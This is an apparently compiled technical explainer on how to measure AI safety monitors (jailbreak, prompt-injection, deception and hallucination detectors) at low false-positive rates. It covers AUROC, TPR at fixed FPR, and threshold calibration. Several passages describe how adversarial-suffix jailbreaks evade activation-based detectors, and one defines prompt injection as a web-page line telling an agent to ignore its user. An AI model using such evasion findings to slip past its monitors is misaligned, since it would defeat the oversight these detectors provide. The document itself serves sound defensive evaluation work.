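Accuracy is the share of all texts that a monitor classifies correctly, so a miss and a false alarm lower it equally. When harmful texts are rare, a monitor that never raises an alarm can be more accurate than one that catches half of them. If 100 texts in a million are harmful, the monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate. A monitor with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0.1% is only 99.9% accurate, because it raises about 1,000 false alarms.

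A monitor that does nothing scores only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, but the metric counts each miss as equal to (1 − π)/π false alarms, where π is the base rate. That is 9,999 false alarms for the company above, and 19 for a hallucination monitor if a model invents 5% of the names in its answers. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that it is almost certainly inappropriate either to treat all mistakes as equally serious or to weight them in inverse proportion to class size. People adopt these conventions for convenience, without considering how serious each mistake is.

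Balanced accuracy is the right figure when the trade-off it implies between false alarms and misses is reasonable. A law firm, for example, might well accept 19 needless checks to avoid one invented citation. Balanced accuracy also suits research not aimed at deployment, such as a test of whether a detector can distinguish lies from honest answers at a threshold fixed beforehand. Its chance level is always 0.5 and it doesn't depend on the mix of texts, so results from a dataset with 10% lies are comparable with results from one with 50%. It is a poor headline figure for a misuse monitor whose alarms people have to read, because it doesn't account for how many they can read.

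### F1

F1 depends on the mix of texts in the test set. The next table gives F1 for the loose threshold (TPR 90%, FPR 10%) and the strict one (TPR 50%, FPR 0.1%) from the section on operating points.

| Share of texts that are harmful | Loose threshold | Strict threshold | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.02 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.0002 |

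An evaluator whose test set is 50% harmful texts would choose the loose threshold, and one whose test set is 1% harmful texts would choose the strict one, although each threshold has the same TPR and FPR on both sets. On the 50% set, an F1 of 0.70 is barely better than the 0.67 a classifier would get by flagging everything.

Maximizing F1 also treats a miss as worse when the monitor is weak than when it is strong, which makes little sense because a missed attack does the same damage either way. F1 equals 2 × hits / (alarms + harmful texts). Lowering the threshold just enough to flag one more text, with probability p of being harmful, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so F1 rises only if p is more than half of its current value. If a monitor's best F1 is 0.9, the threshold that achieves it is a 45% chance of harm, which is the right choice when a miss is 1.2 times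 as bad as a false alarm. If the best F1 is 0.2, the threshold is 10%, which is right when a miss is nine times as bad.

### AUROC

AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 100%, weighted equally. If an operator can tolerate an FPR of at most 1%, 99% of the weight falls on thresholds they would never use.

Some real monitors come close to monitor A. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusal training. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of stored benign and malicious prompts. On Llama-3, it had an AUROC of 0.918 against SAA, an attack that adds a specially chosen string of characters to a harmful request. Its threshold was set on separate prompts from real users and was meant to flag 5% of benign prompts. In the test, it flagged 3.2% of benign prompts and caught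 1 of 500 attacks. If the scores for benign prompts and attacks had been normally distributed with the same spread, a monitor with this AUROC would have caught about 55% of the attacks at a 3.2% FPR.

On Llama-2, MTK's TPR against SAA jumped from 11% to 100% as the FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, probably because the attacks' scores were bunched just below the threshold. The original SAA prompts all contain the same request, which might explain the bunching, so Tehabsim and colleagues built a version with 850 different requests. On Llama-3, MTK still caught only 0.7% of them, but it caught 97% once the added strings were removed.

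AUROC can also undervalue a monitor like B. The same paper includes a simple baseline that flags high-perplexity text, to which a language model assigns low probability. Averaged over twelve types of attack on Llama-2, the AUROC was 0.574 for the baseline and 0.935 for MTK. At thresholds meant to give a 1% FPR, however, the baseline caught 17.1% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%, and the baseline raised fewer false alarms. The baseline detects the strange strings in SAA perfectly but barely detects most other attacks.

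Gao found a less extreme gap with activation monitors for AI agents. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.957, but its TPR was only 64% at a threshold certified to keep the FPR within 5%, and 74% at one certified for 10%. Gao had decided beforehand that a usable monitor needed a TPR of at least 80% at both thresholds.

### The case for AUROC

Many researchers still use AUROC as their main figure. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang et al., 2026), for example, uses it to compare 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it can reveal a good ranking that a badly placed threshold would hide, as happened to the mean probe in Aletheia's Quest. AUROC also doesn't change with the base rate, and it makes good use of small test sets. With 200 harmful and 200 benign texts, it uses all 40,000 harmful-benign pairs, whereas TPR at 1% FPR depends heavily on the third-highest benign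 score.

Whether AUROC is appropriate depends on the research question. *Beyond Liars' Bench* uses it to measure how well a model's activations separate lies from truth, which doesn't depend on any particular operating point. AUROC can also help explain a low TPR. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the detector HiddenDetect caught no SAA attacks on Llama-3 at a 5% FPR, and its AUROC of 0.090 shows that it ranked nearly all of them below benign prompts. Loosening its threshold would therefore be useless, though loosening MTK's might help.

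The usual reply is that ROC curves often cross. When they do, the monitor with the higher AUROC may be worse over almost the whole range an operator would use. Hand expects crossings to be common because researchers tend to compare similar classifiers. Hand also cites a study in which a single classifier was best at every threshold on only one of ten datasets.

Operators rarely know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, so it is reasonable to average the expected cost over a range of cost ratios. Hand showed that AUROC amounts to such an average, but that the weights on the ratios come from the classifier itself, which is his main objection to the measure.

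To see why, scale the two costs so that they add up to 1, and suppose the scores are calibrated probabilities. A threshold of t is then the best choice when a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t. If t is drawn at random from the monitor's own scores, the expected cost averages out at

average cost = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC)

The monitor with the higher AUROC therefore has the lower average loss, but the two averages cover different assumptions about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a monitor's scores all lie between 0.3 and 0.7, its average covers cases where a miss is between 0.4 and 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If another's scores are all near 0.01 or 0.99, its average covers cases where one kind of mistake is about 99 times as bad as the other. Hand compares this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers.

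Hand proposes the H measure, which uses the same weights for every classifier. The default weights are highest where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which makes them a poor fit for rare and severe misuse. Only about three millionths of the total weight falls on cases where a miss is more than 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Hand recommends replacing the default weights when the evaluator knows something about how bad each mistake is, and reporting the default version as well.

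*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, by Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, disputes the charge that AUROC is incoherent. Hand also mentions that AUROC can be interpreted the same way for every classifier, as the average TPR if all FPRs are equally likely. That interpretation is consistent, but no operator considers an FPR of 60% as likely as one of 0.1%. For monitors, this unrealistic assumption seems a stronger reason than Hand's to look beyond AUROC, and it would still hold if Hand were wrong.

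### Area under the precision–recall curve

Average precision is the mean of precision over all levels of recall from 0 to 100%. False alarms with the highest scores lower it most, since one false alarm among the first ten alarms lowers precision by ten percentage points, while one among the first thousand lowers it by a tenth of a point. Average precision doesn't correspond to a single fixed weight for misses relative to false alarms. It suits reviewers who start with the highest scores and stop when they run out of time.

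Like F1, it depends on the mix of texts. When monitor A's recall is r, its FPR is 1%, so its precision is

πr / (πr + 0.01 × (1 − π))

Averaging this over r gives an area of 0.95 when half the texts are harmful and 0.005 when 100 in a million are. A monitor with random scores would get about π, which is 0.0001 in the second case, so 0.005 is 50 times better than chance. An evaluator who reports this area should therefore give the base rate beside it, and ideally recalculate the area for the base rate expected in deployment.

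### TPR at a fixed false-positive rate

TPR at fixed FPR became popular in research on membership inference, where an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), Carlini, Chien and colleagues argued that researchers should compare attacks by their TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or less, because average accuracy doesn't show whether an attack can identify any training record with confidence. Most earlier attacks did badly on this measure, while the team's new attack was ten times as powerful as earlier ones at low FPRs. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) described a growing consensus in favour of reporting TPR at low FPRs.

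For example, suppose one attack identifies 1% of the training records with certainty and guesses about the rest, while another raises every training record's score very slightly. Both can have an AUROC of 0.505. At an FPR of 0.1%, the first finds 1.1% of the training records and the second finds 0.11%, hardly better than the 0.1% expected by chance.

The argument also applies to AI monitors, since they too look for rare cases and must raise few false alarms. But the standard for success is different. Exposing 1% of the people in a medical dataset is a serious breach of privacy, whereas a misuse monitor that catches 1% of attacks offers almost no protection. A deception monitor with a TPR of 1% could still be useful if the model lies hundreds of times and one confirmed lie is enough to start an investigation.

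TPR at fixed FPR measures the detection rate at a given limit on false alarms, without averaging over thresholds or assigning a weight to misses. It is therefore only as relevant as that limit, and a small change in the limit can change the result completely. Monitor A, for example, catches everything at an FPR of 1.1% and nothing at 0.9%. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting TPR at several FPRs, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, or by plotting the ROC curve with a logarithmic scale for FPR. They should also say how they set the threshold, since choosing it from the test set's ROC curve uses the test labels.

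TPR at 1% FPR is also noisy. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) omits it for datasets with fewer than 100 benign examples, where a single false alarm would push the FPR above 1%. Its five deception probes had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72 on unfamiliar data, but their TPRs at 1% FPR were only 1.8% to 7.5%. The probe with the lowest AUROC had a slightly higher TPR than one with an AUROC of 0.679, but the difference of half a percentage point could easily be chance.

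A method can raise AUROC while lowering TPR at a low FPR. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam using one to ten spam emails. Adding many ordinary emails to the training set generally worked better than using equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails. For the best probes, this raised AUROC by 0.045 and TPR at 1% FPR by 0.093 on similar emails. On text messages, it raised AUROC by 0.012 but lowered TPR at 1% FPR by 0.031.

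### Accuracy and recall in Reasoning's Razor

In *Reasoning's Razor*, published in October 2025, Chegini and colleagues at Apple studied whether a language model is a better monitor if it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They found that the answer depends on which performance figure is used.

They tested models on detecting unsafe prompts and replies, and on checking answers against retrieved documents. Five were general-purpose models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families, and three were reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1). The other three were each fine-tuned for one of the tasks: a Llama-3-8B that they trained for safety detection, and two existing hallucination detectors, Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B.

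Each model ran once with reasoning and once without. To get a score, the team wrote the model's answer up to the verdict, then compared the probabilities of the two possible verdicts, such as "Safe" and "Unsafe". The default threshold was 0.5. The table gives averages over nine safety datasets and six hallucination datasets, weighted by size.

| | Safety, reasoning on | Safety, reasoning off | Hallucination, reasoning on | Hallucination, reasoning off |
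|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Lynx-8B | Lynx-8B |
| Accuracy at 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.843 |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| TPR at 3% FPR | 32.2% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 46.0% | 62.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |

With reasoning on, the safety monitor catches 76.9% of unsafe texts at the default threshold, where its FPR is 15.3%, but only 13.8% at an FPR of 1%. The hallucination monitor's TPR falls from 82.9%, at an FPR of 17.3%, to 35.4% at an FPR of 1%. A stricter threshold lowers any monitor's TPR, so these falls don't by themselves show that reasoning does harm. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the default figures would predict TPRs at 1% FPR of about 29% for the safety monitor and 33% for the hallucination monitor. The hallucination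 monitor's fall is therefore about as large as expected, while the safety monitor's is much larger.

The comparison with reasoning off is better evidence. At 1% FPR, the safety monitor catches 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning, nearly three times as many as with reasoning. Across the paper's 19 combinations of model and task, reasoning gives higher accuracy in 16, a higher AUROC in 9, and a higher TPR at 1% FPR in none. (One of the nine is doubtful, because the paper lists the same AUROCs for Lynx-8B and Lynx-70B on one dataset, probably a copying error.) Some individual datasets are exceptions. On CovidQA, a set of questions about COVID-19, for example, QwQ-32B catches 70.6% of hallucinations at 1% FPR with reasoning and 26.6% without.

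Chegini and colleagues present their results as a trade-off between accuracy and recall at a low FPR. For safety detection, some of that trade-off probably comes from the default threshold. On a dataset of prompts from OpenAI, the fine-tuned safety monitor was 66.6% accurate without reasoning and 81.4% accurate with it, but its AUROC was higher without reasoning (0.950 against 0.921). An AUROC of 0.950 means that some threshold gives a balanced accuracy of at least 0.84. The monitor without reasoning therefore ranked these prompts well, but its threshold was poorly placed. Tuning the threshold for both versions would show how much of reasoning's accuracy advantage remains.

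Chegini and colleagues attribute the low recall to reasoning polarising the scores. With reasoning on, most scores are below 0.1 or above 0.9, even when the verdict is wrong. Without it, more scores lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong verdicts tend to have less extreme scores. Recall falls when some benign texts score as high as the clearest attacks, because the threshold then has to be above nearly everything to keep false alarms at 1%. Extreme scores alone would not lower recall, since TPR at a fixed FPR depends only on the order of the scores. On XSTest, a set of replies to prompts that sound dangerous, the safety monitor with reasoning caught 97.4% of unsafe replies at the default threshold but none at 1% FPR. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at 1% FPR.

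To see how this happens, the team stopped the reasoning after each token and calculated the score. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. The average over all false alarms also rose steadily. That rise doesn't by itself show that reasoning is biased, because the team selected texts whose final score was above 0.5, and the average for such texts could rise even if reasoning were unbiased. At the default threshold, reasoning removed many false alarms. Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts when it didn't reason. Reasoning corrected 705 of these and added 63 new ones, leaving 453. The problem at 1% FPR arises because the model is very confident about the errors that remain.

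The paper doesn't describe a separate calibration set, and its definition of TPR at 1% FPR suggests that the thresholds were set on the test data, separately for each dataset. An operator with one fixed threshold would probably get worse results than those reported. But this choice of thresholds is unlikely to explain the difference between 13.8% and 40.0%, because both versions had the same advantage. A threshold extremely close to 1 might also be harder to transfer to new data, which would reduce the performance of the monitor with reasoning more.

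Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning recovers much of the lost recall. On CovidQA, QwQ-32B catches 79.2% of hallucinations at 1% FPR with the average, more than in either mode alone. The average isn't always best, since for safety detection with Qwen2.5-32B it gives a TPR of 33.0%, compared with 36.1% without reasoning. Asking the model to state its confidence from 0 to 100 works badly. For QwQ-32B on the safety datasets, the stated confidence gives a TPR of 10.0% without reasoning and 15.5% with it, while the probabilities of the verdicts give 30.6% and 16.8% on the same prompts. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, so many texts share the same score and no threshold can separate them.

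### Rankings of prompt-injection detectors

A prompt injection is text meant to override a model's instructions, such as a line on a web page telling an AI agent to ignore its user. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained detectors of injections and jailbreaks on 694 prompts. The simplest used word frequencies, and others used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) or fine-tuned versions of the language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Some also used a score from hand-written rules for detecting signs such as fake system messages.

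Each threshold was chosen on validation data to maximise macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign prompts. For each test set, the table compares the detector that had the highest macro-F1 with the one that caught the most attacks at a 1% false positive rate. All figures are averages over three rounds of training on different splits of the data.

| Test set | Best macro-F1 | TPR of that detector at 1% FPR | Best TPR at 1% FPR |
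|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | RoBERTa with rules, 0.954 | 56% | DeBERTa, 74% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | DeBERTa, 0.753 | 34% | RoBERTa with rules, 46% |
| Injections and harmless prompts that resemble them | Word frequencies, 0.808 | 23% | DeBERTa, 35% |
| Larger injection benchmark | Embeddings with rules, 0.730 | 6% | RoBERTa with rules, 12% |

A different detector is best on each test set, and a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector catches more attacks at every FPR. On the harmless prompts that resemble injections, the word-frequency detector has an AUROC of 0.923 and DeBERTa has 0.878. The word-frequency detector also catches more attacks at 10% FPR, 75% to 64%, but DeBERTa leads by 12 points at 1% FPR, so the ROC curves cross. That lead is uncertain because DeBERTa's TPR at 1% FPR had a standard deviation of 19 points across the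 three rounds.

On the test set from the same sources as the training data, two detectors have almost identical AUROCs of 0.933 and 0.932, but their TPRs at 1% FPR are 51% and 10%. This gap is weak evidence of a real difference between the detectors because the set contains only 40 benign prompts. With so few, an FPR of at most 1% allows no false alarms, and a single benign prompt with an unusually high score could account for the gap.

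Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor probability calibration explains why some detectors rank well overall but do badly at low FPRs, and they suggest trying temperature scaling. Temperature scaling keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't raise the TPRs in their tables, which they read off the ROC curve of the test data. To catch more attacks at 1% FPR, a detector would have to rank more of them above the highest-scoring benign prompts, which requires better training data or a better model.

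## Collecting enough data to measure a low false-positive rate

Akinrele and Gowda's set of 40 benign prompts is far too small to measure an FPR of 1%. Even a detector that raised no false alarms on those prompts could have a true FPR of 7%. If a monitor's true FPR is p and the benign texts are independent, the chance of no false alarms in n texts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

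upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

To claim an FPR of at most 0.1%, an evaluator therefore needs to test about 3,000 benign texts without a false positive. Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that never appeared in a trial because, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, not seeing a side effect doesn't mean the drug never causes it.

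If the classifier raises one false alarm on n harmless texts, the 95% upper bound on its false-positive rate is about 4.7/n, and if it raises five, the bound is about 10.5/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would then take about 4,700 or 10,500 texts. The evaluator should fix n in advance, because adding texts until the bound falls below the target makes it more likely to do so by chance.

Estimating a low FPR takes far more data than bounding it. The relative standard error of the estimate is about 1/√(np), where n is the number of benign texts, p is the FPR, and np is the expected number of false alarms. Reducing this error to 10% requires about 100 false alarms, which means about 100,000 benign texts at an FPR of 0.1%. With 25,000 texts, the error is about 20%, which is probably good enough for deciding how many reviewers to hire.

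### How far off a threshold can be

Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold at the k-th highest of n benign calibration scores, and the monitor flags anything strictly above it. To find the true FPR, replace each score with the share of all benign traffic that scores higher. If the scores are continuous, so that no two texts tie, these shares behave like n random numbers between 0 and 1. The true FPR is the k-th smallest of them. For it to equal x, k − 1 of the numbers must fall below x and n − k above it, so its probability density is proportional to

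x^(k−1) × (1 − x)^(n−k)

This is the Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with mean k/(n + 1). The table applies it to thresholds chosen for a target FPR of 1%.

| Benign texts (n) | Rank of threshold (k) | 95% range of true FPR | Chance that true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.03% to 3.6% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.7% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 49% |

More data narrows the range, but the true FPR still exceeds the target about half the time because the threshold is set to meet the target with no margin.

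*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests that about 1,000 calibration texts are enough for most purposes. That advice comes from an example with a 10% error target, where 1,000 texts keep the true rate between about 8% and 12%. The relative spread is roughly 1/√k, where k is the expected number of errors in the calibration set, so a 1% target needs about ten times as many texts for the same relative precision.

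The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality is a more general alternative. With probability 1 − δ, the measured and true FPR differ by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

at every threshold at once, whether or not scores tie. With n = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, which is useless for a 1% target. Getting the margin down to one point takes about 18,400 texts. If a monitor flagged 5% of 1,000 benign texts, the inequality would guarantee only that its true FPR was below about 9.3%.

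A threshold can work well even when the bound on its error is loose. Xue and colleagues prove a similar bound for their two-stage hallucination detector, which has a threshold for each stage. They choose both thresholds on 400 validation answers, so the rarer class has at most 200. With 100 candidate values for each threshold, the bound allows the FPR to be off by at least 21 percentage points. In their experiments, though, thresholds chosen on other questions did nearly as well as thresholds chosen on the test questions.

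### Meeting the target with stated confidence

To be confident of meeting the target, the evaluator has to aim below it. Let α be the target and t the threshold that exactly a share α of benign traffic exceeds. The evaluator's threshold is too low only if fewer than k of the n calibration texts score above t. The number that do follows a binomial distribution, so

P(true FPR > α) = Σ C(n, j) × α^j × (1 − α)^(n−j), summed from j = 0 to k − 1

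The evaluator chooses the largest k that keeps this probability at or below δ, the accepted risk of missing the target.

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) proposes this rule, though with ranks counted from the lowest score. Neyman–Pearson classification means minimising one kind of error while capping the other. The paper's algorithm also splits the benign data in half, training the classifier on one half and setting the threshold on the other, because a classifier's scores on its own training data are unrepresentative of its scores on new data.

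In a simulation of 1,000 datasets, the target false-positive rate (FPR) was 5%. When the threshold was the lowest one that kept the measured FPR within 5%, only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true FPR below 5%. Five-fold cross-validation did no better. With the rank rule, at least 95% of the classifiers met the target.

The next table gives the rank for a 1% target and 95% confidence. The last column uses the normal distributions from the section on new data, with benign scores centered at 0 and harmful scores at 3. For these distributions, recall at an FPR of exactly 1% is 75%.

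| Benign calibration texts | Threshold | Average true FPR | Recall at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 298 or fewer | None qualifies | – | – |
| 299 | Highest score | 0.33% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 5th highest | 0.50% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 84th highest | 0.84% | 73% |

The minimum sample is log δ / log(1 − α), rounded up. It is 2,995 for a 0.1% target and 59 for a 5% target. (Tong and colleagues also give 45 for a 10% target at 95% confidence and 29 for a 5% target at 90%, but they have swapped those two figures.)

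Gao applied the rule to monitors for AI agents. One benchmark of web tasks had only 23 independent benign cases for calibration, too few to certify even a 10% false-positive target, so the monitor had no threshold and raised no alarms. Gao rightly reports this as an abstention, because a false-positive rate of zero would look like a success even though the monitor couldn't raise alarms.

The guarantee assumes that new traffic comes from the same source as the calibration data. Gao's results on AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection against AI agents, show how to check this. The threshold was set from 100 benign cases, and the rule put its FPR below 8.9% with 95% confidence. It then flagged 14 of 75 benign test cases, or 18.7%. Gao combined the Beta distribution of the threshold's true FPR with the chance variation among 75 test cases and calculated a 0.17% probability of 14 or more false alarms.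 Bad luck in calibration is therefore unlikely to explain the result, and the test cases probably differed from the calibration cases.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise. For false alarms, the method from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, chooses the lowest threshold for which

(false alarms in the calibration set + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

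Conformal risk control keeps the average FPR over many calibration sets at or below α, but a particular calibration set can still give a higher FPR. With 1,000 benign texts and a 1% target, it sets the threshold at the tenth-highest score, while the Neyman–Pearson rule uses the fifth-highest. A threshold at the tenth-highest score has a 46% chance of a true FPR above 1%. However, conformal risk control needs only 99 benign texts for a 1% target, compared with 299 for the Neyman–Pearson rule.

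Angelopoulos and colleagues show how much the error varies across random splits of the data in a medical imaging example, where the error is the share of tumour pixels that a model misses. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target, the error averaged 9.87% over 1,000 splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the errors were normally distributed, about 45% of the splits had an error above 10%.

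An average guarantee seems reasonable for an operator who recalibrates every week, since weeks with false-positive rates above and below the target partly cancel out. An operator who calibrates once and keeps the threshold for a year should prefer the Neyman–Pearson rule.

Conformal risk control also requires an error rate that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. The FPR qualifies, but the share of alarms that are wrong doesn't, because raising the threshold can remove a larger fraction of the correct alarms than of the false ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) deals with a similar quantity, the share of bad answers among those a model doesn't withhold. It calculates an upper bound for each of K candidate thresholds and divides the accepted risk δ by K to account for testing several thresholds. With 20 candidates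 and δ = 5%, the bound after zero errors rises from about 3/n to about 6/n.

### Monitoring an output as the model writes it

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested both kinds of guarantee on monitors that check an output while the model is still producing it. A second model scores how safe the output looks after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time that score falls below a fixed threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of safe outputs with an alarm at any step. The team set the threshold either with conformal risk control or with a bound that holds for 95% or some other chosen share of calibration sets. (They use the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which is slightly more cautious than the binomial rule for yes-or-no errors.)

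They compared these monitors with two versions of the e-valuator, an earlier method that estimates at each step whether the scores so far look more like those of a bad output or a good one. They tested the methods on math solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%, and on two collections of harmful conversations.

Both simple monitors kept false alarms within their targets. On Mistral's solutions, one version of the e-valuator raised more false alarms than its 5% and 10% targets allowed, probably because its guarantee assumes known score distributions and the method has to estimate them. On the mathematics problems, the e-valuators caught more wrong solutions, but the simple monitors raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a solution.

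The choice of score affected recall more than the calibration method did. Recall on harmful conversations was close to 100% with a classifier trained to judge unfinished text, but stayed below 80% with Llama Guard, a general-purpose guard model, on a different dataset. When the team scored Mistral's solutions using Mistral's own word probabilities instead of the scoring model, recall at a 30% false alarm target fell from over 90% to about 50%.

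The lowest target was a false-positive rate of 5%, so these results provide little evidence about a misuse monitor that needs a rate of 0.1%. At 0.1%, setting any threshold with the stronger guarantee would require about 3,000 safe outputs.

### Tied scores

A prompted judge that scores texts from 0 to 100 tends to repeat a few round numbers. Suppose that of 1,000 benign texts, three score 95, twelve score 90 and the rest score 80 or less. For a 1% target, the Neyman–Pearson rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score, which is 90. The monitor flags 0.3% of these texts if it flags only scores above 90, but 1.5%, which is over the target, if it also flags scores of exactly 90.

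If the monitor flags only scores strictly above the threshold, ties can only make the true FPR lower than the Beta distribution predicts, so the guarantee still holds, but the monitor may lose recall. Gao changed the rule for the saved AgentDojo thresholds from "at or above" to "above", which altered no decisions because no test score equalled a threshold.

An evaluator can recover some of the lost recall by using finer scores, such as the probability the judge assigns to its verdict or the average score over several runs. The evaluator could also flag a random share of the texts that score exactly 90, but it would be hard to explain to users why one of two equally suspicious requests went through.

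### Related texts and repeated checks

The sample-size rules count independent texts. Suppose 10,000 benign conversations come from 500 users with 20 conversations each, and false alarms for the same user have a correlation ρ of 0.3. With m conversations per user, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) = 10,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 1,500

Keeping one conversation per user would make the rank rule valid but leave only 500 conversations. If the evaluator keeps all 10,000, any resampling should draw users and include all of each user's conversations. Conformal risk control tolerates some dependence because it needs only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the texts, including the new one, carries no information. Gao notes that the Neyman–Pearson guarantee also needs independence.

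Duplicates across datasets are another form of dependence. In a public dataset on predicting refusals, Gao found that 207 of 969 test requests also appeared in the official training data, and 52 of those were in the set used for calibration. Removing all 207 lowered the best monitor's recall at the 5% threshold only from 71.9% to 70.7%.

Repeated checks within one conversation need a different fix because their combined false-positive rate depends on how correlated they are. Ten independent checks with a 5% FPR each give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, while ten checks that always agree give 5%. The evaluator can handle this without knowing the correlation by taking the highest score in each benign conversation and applying the rank rule to those maxima, counting each conversation once.

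*Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) uses reference sequences to calibrate detectors that accumulate evidence token by token. It sets each threshold at the 250th-highest of 4,999 maxima from these sequences, for a target false-positive rate (FPR) of 5%. Over 700 tokens, the measured FPR was between 3.0% and 6.0% in 12 combinations of detector and test data. Under the Beta distribution, the true FPR would be between about 4.4% and 5.6%, so the rest of the spread must come from limited test data or differences between the test and reference sequences. The calibrated thresholds were about half as high as the standard ones, which hold for sequences of any length. The lower thresholds catch more, but their guarantee doesn't extend to conversations longer than those in the calibration set.

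### Mislabelled benign texts

A few harmful texts labelled as benign can push a strict threshold much too high, because a good monitor gives them the highest scores in the benign set. Suppose the scores follow the same normal distributions as before, but 0.5% of the "benign" calibration texts are actually harmful.

| Target FPR | Recall with clean labels | Recall with 0.5% mislabelled | True FPR with 0.5% mislabelled |
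|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 70% | 0.65% |
| 0.1% | 46% | 19% | 0.005% |

At the target false-positive rate of 0.1%, nearly all of the apparent false alarms are correct detections, and the threshold has to rise until the monitor misses most attacks.

The remedy takes little work, since only the highest-scoring texts affect the threshold. For a 0.1% target and 10,000 benign texts, a reviewer can read the top 50 or 100 and correct their labels. The reviewer should see them mixed with lower-scoring texts and without their scores, because knowing how the monitor scored a text may influence the label. If many of the top texts turn out to be positives, the reviewer should continue further down the list.

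### Few positives

The number of harmful texts limits how precisely we can measure recall, but it doesn't affect the FPR. If a monitor catches 35 of 50 attacks, the 95% interval for recall runs from 55% to 82%. If it catches 10 of 10, true recall could still be as low as 74%.

A small test set can show that a monitor fails. One of Gao's AgentDojo monitors caught none of 38 positive cases at its 5% threshold, so its recall is below 7.6% with 95% confidence. Gao labels the test "support-insufficient" because he had required at least 40 positive cases in advance, but even if the monitor had caught two more cases, its measured recall would have been only 5%.

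A developer with only a handful of real positives can't spare any for validation, so Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the settings of their probes in advance. Their test set still had many positives, which such a developer wouldn't have. They also had a language model write extra spam for training. Doubling the number of positives this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but increasing it ten- or twentyfold made the probes worse. Some of the generated emails were very similar to each other. Rewritten versions of the same attack can also be very similar, so 100 versions of five attacks shouldn't count as 100 positives when measuring recall.

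### Separating the two sources of uncertainty

Measured recall at a target FPR varies because the benign calibration texts set the threshold and because the harmful test texts determine how many attacks score above it. An evaluator can measure both effects by resampling saved scores, without running the model again:

1. Draw a new calibration set of the same size from the benign scores, with replacement, and set the threshold again. Apply it to the original harmful texts. Repeating this a few thousand times gives the spread in recall due to the threshold.
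2. Keep the original threshold and resample the harmful texts instead. This gives the spread due to the limited number of positives.
3. Resample both sets each time to get the total.

The table gives approximate standard deviations of recall, in percentage points, for the normal distributions at a 1% target.

| Benign texts | Harmful texts | Due to threshold | Due to positives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
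| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1.2 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.7 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

With 50 attacks, collecting ten times as many benign texts barely helps. With 1,000 attacks, it cuts the total uncertainty by more than half.

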